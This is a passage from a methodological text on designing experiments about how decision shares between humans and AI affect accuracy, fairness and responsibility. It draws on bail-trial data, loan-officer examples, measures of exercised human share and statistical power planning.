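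That seems to contradict Mok and colleagues, but their participants judged the fairness of predictions about strangers and saw some of those predictions fail. Schaap and colleagues instead asked people whether they would accept a decision about their own money or love life. An experiment on shares may also give different results depending on whether participants judge decisions about other people or about themselves.

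Information can change human decisions even when the share stays the same. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, asked people to estimate how well test-takers had done in maths and showed them the average score of similar test-takers as a guide. When that average combined men and women, participants estimated on average that women had done worse, although they had done better. When it covered only test-takers of the same gender, the estimated gap was indistinguishable from zero. Participants had full authority over their estimates in both conditions. If a bank increased its AI's share and gave the AI new data at the same time, either could explain a change in its officers' decisions.

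Adding a condition in which a second human replaces the AI, as in Kirchkamp and Strobel's dictator game, shows whether an effect comes from the machine or from sharing the decision. The second human needs the same share as the AI, so an experiment with an 80/20 split between a person and an AI also needs an 80/20 split between two people.

Any test for synergy needs an arm in which the AI decides alone, and this arm also provides the fully automated end of the response curve. If the cases have known answers, the arm adds almost no work, because the researcher only has to score the AI's recorded decisions. But measuring how people react to full automation requires a separate group of participants.

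### When to plant machine errors

An AI that is right 90 percent of the time makes three mistakes in 30 cases on average. If the mistakes occur at random, about 4 percent of participants would see none and about 7 percent would see six or more. This matters because a single wrong prediction was enough to produce the gap that Mok and colleagues found. Researchers should therefore give every condition the same number of AI mistakes and randomise when they occur, so that an early mistake doesn't affect one condition more than another.

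Adding errors makes sense when the question is how well people catch them. The safest way is to pick real cases on which the AI failed instead of inventing false outputs. If the AI failed on 10 of the 40 cases, participants should be told that it is right on 75 percent of the cases they will see, even if its usual accuracy is 90 percent.

Adding extra AI errors to an experiment distorts the overall result. Suppose people are right in 95 percent of cases when the AI is right and 40 percent when it is wrong. In an experiment with equal numbers of both, they would be right 67.5 percent of the time. At the AI's normal error rate of 10 percent, the figure would be 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5 percent. This correction assumes that people trust the AI equally in both settings, but they may grow more suspicious when it fails half the time. A researcher who mainly wants to know average accuracy should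 keep the normal error rate.

### Imagined managers and real ones

*Toward human-centered AI management* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) compares three ways of studying how workers react when an AI manages them. Reactions in vignette studies are mostly negative. People tend to underestimate how well they will adapt to change, and most know AI managers only from critical news stories. They may also answer an easier question than the one asked, such as whether they would like to switch now.

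Case studies of companies that already use AI managers find more positive reactions, but the studies have other weaknesses. Companies adopt AI first where it suits the work, and employees who worry about their jobs may exaggerate how satisfied they are. Most of the studies also lack a comparison group with human managers.

A field experiment combines real experience with random assignment. Dong and colleagues hired 504 people on MTurk to take a 15-minute personality test, with a $1.30 bonus if their manager judged that they had taken it seriously. The manager was either an algorithm or a researcher, and both applied the same criteria. The next day, 363 of them returned for the verdict, which was deliberately wrong for half. The researchers later told participants the truth and paid everyone who had been wrongly denied the bonus.

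Participants worked equally seriously for both managers, and their motivation, fairness ratings and willingness to do similar work again did not differ significantly. By contrast, 66 percent of 488 people in the team's UK survey disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.

The experiment is weaker evidence that workers don't care who manages them. With 363 people, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in fairness of about 0.3 standard deviations. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's vignettes, the gap between a human alone and a machine alone was about half that. Working for an unseen researcher for a quarter of an hour is also very different from working for a boss for years. But the method would suit an experiment on shares, because a lottery could apply the researcher's verdict to 80 percent of workers and the algorithm's to the rest.

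### What would the person have done?

Experiments on real decisions often lack some of the outcomes, because the decision itself determines which mistakes researchers can see. Nobody learns whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid, or what a defendant required to post bail would have done if released without it.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin. The PSA uses age and criminal history to score the risk that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. A judge then either releases the person on a signed promise to return to court or demands cash bail. Court staff gave the judge the PSA only when the case number was even, which was effectively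 random. The early data cover 1,891 people.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used these data to compare the judge alone, the judge with the PSA and the PSA alone. They counted two kinds of error: releasing someone who then offends, and demanding bail from someone who would not have offended if released. The second kind is invisible. But because assignment was random, both groups should contain the same proportion of people who would not offend if released. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, then fewer of them must face bail there, by the same amount. The published counts for violent crime work out as follows:

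| Per 100 cases | Judge alone | Judge with PSA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested for violence (error) | 3.8 | 4.6 | +0.8 |
| Released, no violence (correct) | 70.9 | 69.7 | −1.2 |
| Bail, but would not have been violent (error) | Unknown | Unknown | +1.2 |
| All errors | Unknown | Unknown | +2.0 |

We can know the difference between the totals without knowing the totals themselves. This reasoning requires that defendants don't know whether the judge saw the PSA, since knowing might change their behaviour.

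Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant effect of the PSA on the judge's errors for any of the three risks, but it may still have made a difference. For violent crime, a simple calculation from the counts gives a 95 percent interval from about 3 fewer errors per 100 cases to 7 more.

The PSA never decided a case alone, so its errors are harder to count. Among the 943 people whom the judge assessed without it, the judge and the PSA disagreed about 284. (Where they agreed, they made the same errors.)

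- The judge released 195 people for whom the PSA recommended bail. Only 36 of all the people released in this group were later arrested for violence, so the PSA would have demanded bail unnecessarily from at least 159 of the 195.
- The judge demanded bail from 89 people whom the PSA would have released. Nobody knows how they would have behaved.

Even if none of those 89 would have been violent, the PSA alone would have made at least 159 − 89 = 70 more unnecessary demands for bail than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such ranges further with data from the other group and defendants' characteristics. They found that the PSA alone would have made significantly more unnecessary demands for bail than the judge, and significantly more errors overall for violent crime. For that risk, the judge's decisions are better than the PSA's as long as an unnecessary demand for bail is at least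 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who turns violent.

The same method can evaluate a machine that wasn't part of the trial, as long as researchers can compute its decisions. Llama 3, an older language model that received only the PSA's inputs, was also harsher and less accurate than the judge. Neither result is much evidence of how a current AI would perform if it could read the whole case file.

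This method works well only when the human and the machine mostly agree. Each unknown outcome could count as an error for either side, so with 89 such cases, 9.4 percent of the group, the difference in error rates could fall anywhere within a range of about 19 percentage points. In a similar trial in Utah, judges who had not seen the PSA demanded bail against its recommendation in 52.7 percent of cases, so the range would be about 105 points and would rule out very little.

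*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach to the Utah trial, which covers 9,855 cases. Judges decided from written files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files. This let them use the outcomes of people whom judges released to estimate what similar people who faced bail would have done if released. The method assumes that the files contain everything relevant that the judges knew, so a judge who remembered a defendant from an earlier case could bias the result. But it can account for the effect of bail, whereas the Dane County analysis counts demanding bail from someone who would offend if released as correct even if the person would offend anyway.

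A bank could avoid much of the problem with random implementation. Suppose a lottery selects the officer's decision 80% of the time and the AI's 20%. If the officer would refuse an applicant and the AI would approve, the bank still grants the loan one time in five and sees whether the applicant repays. Counting each of these outcomes five times makes up for the ones it doesn't see. The only applicants whose repayment it can't estimate are those whom both would refuse, and they can't affect the comparison because the officer and the AI made the same decision. The bank would have to accept some extra defaults, and a court could hardly decide bail by lottery.

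### When one case influences the next

The Dane County analysis also assumes that seeing the PSA in one case doesn't affect how the judge decides another. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt this, because people like to decide consistently. A judge who sees a score in only half the cases might ignore it, or might apply its logic to the other half.

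In one of their models, people follow a recommendation more readily the more often they see one:

chance of following = *b* + *a* × fraction of cases with a recommendation

Suppose that *b* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.6, and that a bank's officers would refuse 30 percentage points more applicants if they always followed the AI. Officers who see recommendations on half of their applications follow them with a probability of 0.5, so the effect is 0.5 × 30 = 15 points. Officers who see them on every application follow them with a probability of 0.8, so the effect is 24 points. An experiment that randomised applications within each officer's workload would therefore measure an effect of 15 points, but the effect would be 24 points if the bank used the AI for every application.

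A partial trial could also overstate the effect of full use, because officers with limited time might follow fewer warnings the more of them they see. Officers who see the AI make mistakes might also stop following its advice. Raji and Liu simulated these patterns with the Dane County data and found that the measured effect could change up to tenfold for some groups of defendants. The simulations assume these habits and don't show that judges have them.

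Imai, Jiang and colleagues tested for spillovers by checking whether the judge's decisions depended on how many cases had come with a PSA on the previous hearing date. They found no sign that they did (p = 0.71), but warned that the test could reliably detect only large effects, such as nearly tripling the odds of a harsher decision. Raji and Liu add that the test shuffles the order of cases but keeps the overall proportion with a PSA at about half, so it would miss a habit that depends on that proportion. The Utah trial kept each defendant in the same condition across arrests, but a judge could still carry habits over from one defendant to another.

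The remedy is to randomise decision-makers as well as cases. Some officers could see the AI's prediction on every application, some on a random half and some on none. If officers in the middle group decide their unassisted applications differently from officers who never see a prediction, the AI is influencing decisions even where they can't see its prediction. If they follow predictions less often than officers who always see them, a trial that shows predictions on only some applications understates the effect of showing them on all. Experiments on shares need the same precaution, because a week with a 20 percent share may still affect how an officer works at 80 percent. Giving each officer a single share avoids this but requires many more officers.

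## How much of the decision did the human really make?

A loan officer who may overrule an AI on every application has full authority over the outcome. But if the officer accepts every recommendation, the bank would lend to the same people without an officer. The officer has been assigned 100 percent of the decision but exercises none of it. Random assignment controls only the share assigned to the human, so a study also has to measure the share the human exercises.

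Wilson and colleagues call presenting such an officer as a safeguard "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing". They advise anyone who reads that there is a human in the loop to ask what that person changes, and whether any evidence supports the answer. They also cite Ben Green's argument that rules requiring human oversight can do harm by letting public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid blame for the results. The research they propose includes surveys of how often people override a machine and how often they go along with it. That is a sensible start, but these rates alone can mislead, because an officer may be right never to override a very accurate system, and another may override often without improving anything.

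### How far does advice move an estimate?

When people give a number, researchers can measure how far a machine's advice moves it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an officer scores an applicant at 40, sees the AI's score of 60 and settles on 45. The weight of advice is (45 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.25. A value of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it completely.

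If the bank then takes a weighted average of the officer's score and the AI's, the exercised human share is the officer's assigned weight multiplied by (1 − weight of advice). With an assigned weight of 80 percent and a weight of advice of 0.25, the share is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent.

The formula is unreliable when the officer's first score is close to the AI's. An officer who starts at 58, sees the AI's score of 60 and ends at 61 has a weight of 1.5, and if the two scores are the same from the start, the weight is undefined. Researchers often drop or cap such values, and they should choose the rule before they see the data. Averages can also be ambiguous, since a mean weight of 0.25 could come from officers who always move a quarter of the way toward the AI's score, or from officers who adopt one score in four and ignore the rest.

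Asking for an initial estimate may change people's behaviour, since they may be reluctant to abandon a number they have committed to. A control group avoids this problem because nobody has to give two estimates. If officers who never see the AI's score of 60 give an applicant 40 on average, and officers who see it from the start give 45, the average weight on the AI's score is again 0.25.

### Overrides, switches and agreement

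For yes-or-no decisions, the override rate is the proportion of recommendations that the human overrides. The switch rate is the proportion of cases in which the human changes an initial answer after seeing the AI's. Both need a stated denominator. The invented bank's officers and AI disagree on 26 of every 100 applications when they judge separately. Suppose the officers then see the AI's decisions, switch to its answer in 13 of those 26 cases, and keep their own in the other 13. Their override rate is 13 percent of all recommendations, and their switch rate is 13 percent of all cases but 50 percent of disagreements.

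The officers now agree with the AI on 87 applications in 100, but they would have agreed on 74 of those without its advice. A colleague who accepts 87 recommendations without opening the files has the same agreement and override rates, so neither rate can show how much an officer relied on the AI. Researchers can distinguish reliance from agreement that would have happened anyway by recording each officer's answer before the advice appears, or by adding a group that never sees the advice.

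Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded answers this way in *AI, Take the Wheel*, a study of a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players. Each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence levels and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams failed to take up correct AI answers in 3.9 percent of opportunities and abandoned their own correct answers for wrong AI ones in 1.7 percent. But when one AI had agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take up the other AI's correct answer 64.5 percent of the time. An AI's agreement can therefore make people harder to correct, and a switch rate would miss this influence because the team keeps its answer. When neither the team nor the AIs had the right answer at first, the team still reached it 5.5 percent of the time, so teams don't always switch to an AI's answer.

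In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) used the same before-and-after method to compare 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

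| Easier trials with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong recommendation | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow a correct recommendation | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched, when the recommendation was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public but no less averse to algorithms. The finding on automation bias is the stronger of the two. It held after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI and scores in the practice rounds, where cadets got 77 percent right and the public 52 percent. But it doesn't show that military training caused the difference, because people weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

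The finding on aversion may partly reflect which trials were included. The paper describes this analysis as limited to trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But the analysis covers 516 trials with cadets and 1,592 with members of the public, which is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice that the design would produce (about 520 and 1,560). If the analysis includes trials in which the advice matched the first answer, many participants counted as rejecting correct advice had been right from the start.

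### What the machine's output leaves unexplained

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a single number for the human's unique contribution. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0. If *X* is the final decision and *Y* is the machine's output, then:

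human share = *H*(*X* given *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

The human share is the uncertainty about the final decision that remains for someone who knows the machine's output, divided by the uncertainty for someone who knows nothing about the case. If the officer always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains once the output is known, so the share is 0. The share is 1 if the output doesn't help predict the decision.

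Suppose the AI approves half of all applications and the officer reverses a random 10 percent of its decisions. Half of the final decisions are still approvals, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the AI's decision can predict the officer's correctly 90 percent of the time, which leaves −0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The human share is therefore 0.47, although the override rate is 0.10.

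The next table adds the assumption that the AI is right 90 percent of the time, whether it approves or refuses.

| What the officer does | Override rate | Human share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0 | 90% |
| Reverses a random 10% | 10% | 0.47 | 82% |
| Reverses exactly the AI's errors | 10% | 0.47 | 100% |
| Reverses a random 50% | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| Reverses everything | 100% | 0 | 10% |

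An officer who rolls a ten-sided die and one who catches every mistake have the same human share, because the measure captures influence whether or not it is useful. The officer in the last row changes every outcome but adds no information, because anyone who knows the AI's decision can predict the officer's perfectly.

The measure also depends on how often the AI approves. If it approved 90 percent of applications and the officer still reversed a random 10 percent, the human share would be 0.69. A share below 1 also doesn't prove that the AI influenced anyone. If half of all applicants would repay, the invented bank's officers would have a human share of 0.83 even if they never saw the AI's decisions, because the officers and the AI are usually right about the same applicants. An experiment should therefore also calculate the human share for an unaided group and use it as the baseline.

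Douer and Meyer's formula assumes stable behaviour, so it doesn't suit officers who are still learning or getting tired. Their theoretical analysis also assumes a perfectly rational user whose information is independent of the machine's. If such a user wants the same things as the system's designers, and the system is more than twice as good as the user at telling cases apart, the human share falls below 20 percent. This holds whether the system waits for approval or acts unless a human stops it, provided time pressure has no effect.

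An average share doesn't show who was responsible for a particular decision. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, illustrate this problem with UBS, a Swiss bank that lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. They add a separate measure of how reasonable a choice was, given what the person knew at the time. It is *e* raised to the power of the chosen option's expected value minus the best option's. If approving a loan is worth 2 and refusing it 1, refusing scores *e*⁻¹, or 0.37, and approving scores 1. This distinguishes a sensible override from a careless one without relying on the outcome. However, the score depends on the units, so doubling the two values to 4 and 2 would lower the score for refusing to 0.14.

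### Do people know how much they contributed?

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes two experiments that tested the model. In the first, 60 students inspected factory items, shown as rectangles, and rejected those that seemed defective. Defective items tended to be taller, and a red or green light showed an automated system's verdict. The researchers controlled how well people could do alone by changing how much the heights of good and defective items overlapped. The table gives each party's approximate accuracy alone.

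| Student alone | System alone | Human share predicted | Human share measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The model predicted behaviour fairly well except when weak inspectors worked with a good system. These inspectors contributed almost four times as much as they should have, apparently because they overrated their own ability. The combined accuracy was equivalent to roughly 84 percent, so their extra contribution made the decisions worse than if they had copied the lights.

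The second experiment gave 30 students a system tuned to avoid missing defects, which also flagged 65 percent of the good items. The students' measured share of the decision was 85 percent, compared with 43 percent with a system that was equally good at telling defective items from good ones but weighted missed defects and false alarms as the students did. How much a person contributes therefore depends on both how good the machine is and whether it is tuned to the same goals.

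After working with each system, the students rated how much they had relied on it. Across the six combinations of student and system in the two experiments, the average contribution students felt they had made closely followed the average measured share (a correlation of 0.94). But six averages can't show whether individuals judge their own contributions accurately. Further analysis suggested that people based their ratings more on how good the system seemed than on how much they had actually contributed.

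People who only watch seem to judge the human's contribution less accurately than those who do the task. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) paired 60 students so that one inspected items with an automated system while the other watched. The inspectors' measured share of the decision was 81 percent with a weak system and 49 percent with a good one. On a seven-point scale, the inspectors rated their own contribution at 4.5 and 2.5 respectively, while the observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1. A manager observing from the outside may therefore blame an officer for an error that was mostly the system's.

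Felt responsibility can also be insensitive to how much choice people have. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, people felt less responsible when the system left them one action than when it left them two, four or six, but their ratings did not differ significantly between two, four and six. A questionnaire might detect when people have no choice but fail to detect a change in their share from 80 to 50 percent. Researchers should measure felt contribution because it may affect effort and blame, but they can't use it in place of the exercised share.

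### Analysing a study when the two shares differ

Suppose a bank randomly assigns its loan officers to one of two rules for averaging their scores with the AI's. The AI's score has a weight of 20 percent under the first rule and 80 percent under the second. The officers see the AI's score before they settle on their own, and their weight of advice is 0.25, meaning they move a quarter of the way from their initial score toward the AI's. The AI's exercised share is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40 percent under the first rule and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85 percent under the second. The default rate is 5.0 percent of loans under the first rule and 4.1 percent under the second.

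The analysis should begin by comparing the groups as assigned, including officers who ignored the AI or copied it (an intention-to-treat analysis). This comparison shows that switching from the first rule to the second reduces defaults by 0.9 percentage points, which is what a bank choosing between the rules needs to know. Random assignment keeps this comparison valid even if no officer behaves as intended.

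Sorting the officers by exercised share instead removes the protection against confounding. If experienced officers rely less on the AI and also make better decisions, a large human share will appear to reduce defaults even if it has no effect.

Instrumental-variable analysis can estimate the effect of the exercised share without sorting people by it. The random assignment serves as the instrument, meaning something that shifts the exercised share but is unrelated to the officers' skill. The simplest version divides one difference between the groups by another:

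effect of exercised share = difference in outcome / difference in exercised share

Defaults fell by 0.9 percentage points across a 45-point difference in exercised machine share, so each extra 10 points of exercised share reduces defaults by 0.2 percentage points. Dividing by the 60-point difference in assigned shares would have given only 0.15.

The instrumental estimate is valid only if the assignment affects the outcome solely through the exercised share. Officers who learn that their score counts for 20 percent may read files less carefully, and the extra mistakes would distort the estimate. Customers who know only the announced share never observe the officers' behaviour, so their fairness ratings respond only to the announcement and the condition fails completely. In both cases, researchers should compare outcomes by assigned share and leave out the instrumental estimate, unless they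 can hold the other effects constant.

The assignment must also change behaviour substantially. If the exercised shares differed by 3 points instead of 45, any chance error in the default rates would affect the estimate 15 times as much. If some officers resent a smaller share and defy the AI more, raising their exercised share, the estimate no longer describes an average effect for any identifiable group. Even when everyone responds as expected, the estimate mainly reflects the officers whose behaviour changed most. Two assigned shares also give only one average slope, which could miss a peak between them.

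An estimate per point of weight of advice can't be compared with one per point of override rate or of Douer and Meyer's human share, so researchers should name their measure of exercised share before collecting data. Random implementation largely avoids this problem if the officers never see the AI's decisions, because the lottery gives each party exactly its assigned chance of deciding the case.

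## How many shares and participants does a study need?

Testing more than two shares shows more of the response curve's shape, but each extra share needs more participants or more time from each participant. Researchers should therefore decide which curve shapes they need to tell apart before working out how many people to recruit.

### Five possible curves

The table gives invented fairness ratings, from 1 to 7, for five response curves that start and end at the same values.

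| Human share | Straight line | Jump | Change at 50% | Plateau | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 60% | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 40% | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If people objected to any machine involvement, ratings would jump as soon as the machine contributed anything, and if they cared only about whether the human or the machine contributed more, ratings would change at 50 percent. The plateau resembles the managers' acceptance curve, which levelled off at a human share of about 70 percent.

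A study that tests only human shares of 100, 80 and 0 percent can't distinguish the change at 50 percent from the plateau, because both give ratings of 5.0, 5.0 and 4.0. It could detect the peak, but would place it at 80 percent instead of 60. The straight line would differ from the plateau only at 80 percent, by 0.2 points.

Also testing 60 and 40 percent would help, since ratings fall by 1.0 points between them if the majority matters and by only 0.3 on the plateau. A single condition at 50 percent would be less useful because neither party has a majority. Adding 20 percent shows whether people object to losing the last of the human involvement. The jump is the hardest to confirm, because a gradual fall that ended at 80 percent would look the same unless the study also tested a share such as 95 percent.

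Six evenly spaced shares are a reasonable choice if any of these curves is possible. A bank choosing only between a human share of 100 percent and one of 80 percent needs to test only those two.

### How many people per share?

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach had about 400 people per condition in their fairness study and assumed a standard deviation of 1.55 points. For a comparison of two groups with 80 percent power and the usual 5 percent significance threshold, the formula is:

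people per condition = 2 × (2.802 × standard deviation / difference)²

The 2.802 is the sum of 1.960, which comes from the significance threshold, and 0.842, which comes from the power.

| Difference to detect | People per condition | People in six conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 400 | 2,400 |
| 0.20 | 940 | 5,700 |
| 0.15 | 1,680 | 10,100 |
| 0.10 | 3,770 | 22,600 |

Halving the difference a study is meant to detect quadruples the number of people it needs. Neighbouring shares on the straight line differ by 0.2 points, so a study with 400 people per condition would usually miss the difference between them.

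These figures assume that each person gives one rating. If each person gives *m* ratings of the same share, for instance in different scenarios, and the ratings correlate at *r*, the researcher can multiply the number of people needed by (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*) / *m*. With three ratings and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is two thirds, so detecting 0.15 points takes about 1,120 people per condition instead of 1,680. Ten ratings reduce this to about 920, but adding more cannot reduce it below 840, because people still differ from one another.

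Counting every rating as a separate person would exaggerate a study's precision. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, about 800 people each gave three fairness ratings. Judging by the reported effect sizes, the simpler tests treated these roughly 2,400 ratings as independent. The regressions, which accounted for repeated ratings by the same person, confirmed the main differences.

A study needs even fewer participants if each person rates several shares. With the same correlation of 0.5, about 840 people who each rated two shares could detect a difference of 0.15 points, compared with 3,360 people in two separate groups. But ratings can change as people rate more scenarios. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study, the average fell from 5.05 for the first scenario to 4.78 for the third, which is more than the 0.15 points this design is meant to detect. Randomising the order keeps that decline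 from favouring any one share.

### When are two shares equally fair?

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach concluded that people perceive decisions made by a human alone and decisions with low human involvement as "equally fair" because the 0.05-point difference was not significant (p = 0.168). In a guide to equivalence testing, Lakens (2017) warns against this inference, because a substantial difference can fail to reach significance when a study is too small.

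An equivalence test requires the researcher to state in advance the smallest difference that would matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. At the 5 percent level, they do so if the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between the negative and positive values of that difference.

If a person's three ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the 0.05-point difference runs from about −0.10 to +0.20. This excludes a difference of 0.31 points, the advantage of high involvement over a human alone, so the two procedures are equivalent if only differences that large matter. If half that difference, about 0.15, matters, the data don't show equivalence, because the interval extends beyond 0.15. If the true difference were zero, showing that it was smaller than 0.15 would take about 1,830 people per condition with one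 rating each, slightly more than detecting a difference of 0.15 would take.

Opposite results also partly cancel out in the overall average, since low involvement scored 0.23 points higher than a human alone in policing but 0.29 points lower in school admissions. A general claim of equal fairness would therefore need a separate successful equivalence test for each service.

A test can also fail to show either a difference or equivalence. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend three-sided testing, which simultaneously checks whether a difference lies below, within or above the chosen limits. They report that it has no less power than the standard equivalence test. If the data support none of the three, the researcher should report that the result is inconclusive.

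### Repeated decisions by the same people

In an experiment on accuracy, each loan officer usually decides many applications, and several officers decide the same ones. A mixed-effects model separates these sources of variation:

log-odds of a correct decision = effect of the share + officer's skill + ease of the case

The effect of the share is a fixed effect, which the study aims to estimate. The officers' skill and the cases' ease are random effects, which the model treats as draws from larger populations. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used this kind of model for clinicians who each reviewed four randomly chosen patient cases, three of them with AI advice. Its random effects accounted for differences in the clinicians' performance and the cases' difficulty.

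The effect of the share can vary from case to case, and recruiting more officers won't average that variation out. Suppose lowering the human share from 100 to 80 percent changes accuracy by different amounts on different applications, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If every officer decides the same 20 applications, the standard error of the average effect (its likely chance error) is at least 10 / √20 = 2.2 points. With 100 applications, the minimum falls to 1 point. A researcher can model this variation by letting the effect of the share differ by case and by officer (random slopes).

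### Planned comparisons

Comparing every pair of six shares takes 15 tests. If the share had no effect, testing each pair at the 5 percent level would produce at least one significant difference more than a third of the time. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to at most 5 percent by dividing the threshold by 15, but detecting a difference of 0.15 points then requires about 3,050 people per condition instead of 1,680.

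A planned contrast tests one specific pattern instead. It multiplies each condition's average by a weight and adds the results, using weights that sum to zero. To test whether holding a majority share matters, the researcher can subtract the average of the 40, 20 and 0 percent conditions from the average of the 100, 80 and 60 percent conditions. Detecting a difference of 0.15 points then takes only 560 people per condition, because the comparison uses every participant's data.

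Studies with many outcomes may need another correction. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users and fitted curves with up to two bends. It controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of false positives among the results declared significant. This is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive.

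### A method from drug trials

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they look for the right dose of a drug. Many use MCP-Mod, which combines a multiple comparison procedure with modelling. As Koenig, Krasnozhon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed MCP‐Mod for Pairwise Comparisons of Several Doses With a Control*, describe it, the method has four steps:

1. Before the trial, the researchers list the response curves they consider plausible.
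2. They turn each curve into a contrast. With groups of equal size, the weight for each dose is the curve's value at that dose minus the curve's average.
3. They calculate a test score for each contrast and compare the highest with a threshold that allows for the number of curves and their similarity.
4. If it passes, they fit one or more of the successful curves and estimate the response at any dose in the range, including doses they did not test.

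Suppose that fairness ratings drop by 0.3 points where the human share crosses 50 percent and are constant on either side, and that each of the six shares has 400 raters. Comparing only the lowest and highest shares gives an expected test statistic of 2.7. A contrast that tests for a change at 50 percent gives 4.7, and even one that tests for a straight-line trend gives 4.2.

Detecting an effect is therefore much easier than identifying its shape. In this example, the straight line would score higher than the true curve about 12 percent of the time. Reducing that to 2.5 percent would take about 1,100 people per condition. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion of MCP-Mod as an efficient statistical methodology for model-based design* (2014) likewise warns that a sample large enough to detect a response is usually too small to estimate the curve or choose a dose.

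The agency requires at least three doses for the test and four for the modelling, counting the placebo. It also mentions a rule of thumb of three to seven candidate curves. A "dose" can be any continuous quantity with ordered values and interpretable differences between them. This includes a probability under random implementation or a weight in an average, but not a level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A fully human decision can replace the placebo.

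Some assumptions from drug trials carry over less well. Researchers often assume that a higher dose won't reduce the benefit, but a larger machine share may first improve a decision and then make it worse. Koenig and colleagues show how a change in direction can make a linear contrast misleading. If people in a four-condition study rated only the smallest machine share as less fair than a fully human decision, and the other two as equally fair, the contrast would suggest that perceived fairness rises with the machine share. Going from 20 to 0 percent human also removes the human entirely, so a smooth curve may not accurately describe what happens between those points.

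The original method can show that the share matters, but not that a particular share is better than a fully human decision. Koenig and colleagues' extension allows that claim only if tests reject every combination of null hypotheses that includes the one for that share. With five shares to compare with the fully human decision, a claim about the 80 percent share would have to pass 16 tests.

### False peaks

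Researchers often look for a peak by fitting a quadratic curve, which adds the square of the share to a straight-line model. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, showed that this method can find peaks that don't exist, and that in some simulations it always does. A quadratic can't level off and stay level, so it may bend downwards to fit a plateau. Suppose the average rating is 5.0 when the human's share is 100, 80, 60 or 40 percent, 4.5 when it is 20 percent and 4.0 when it is 0. The best-fitting quadratic peaks at 73 percent, about 0.15 points above its value at 100 percent, although the average ratings are equal from 40 to 100 percent.

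Simonsohn's alternative, the two-lines test, fits one line to the low values of the predictor and another to the high values. It finds a peak only if the slopes have opposite signs and are both significant. In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) applied it to a survey of 188 workers and their supervisors in which creativity had reportedly peaked at moderate AI use. The quadratic term was significant, but the two-lines test found no evidence of a peak (p = 0.81).

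*Unlocking creativity with artificial intelligence*, the paper Simonsohn criticised, also reports experiments in which 139 business professionals and 319 other working adults collaborated with ChatGPT to a low, moderate or high degree. The results again peaked in the middle. Simonsohn's criticism does not apply to these experiments, because fixed levels allow the middle to be compared directly with both ends, without assuming any curve. However, if researchers pick the best-scoring of several mixed shares after seeing the data, luck will tend to inflate its average, so they should name the expected peak in advance or confirm it with new participants.

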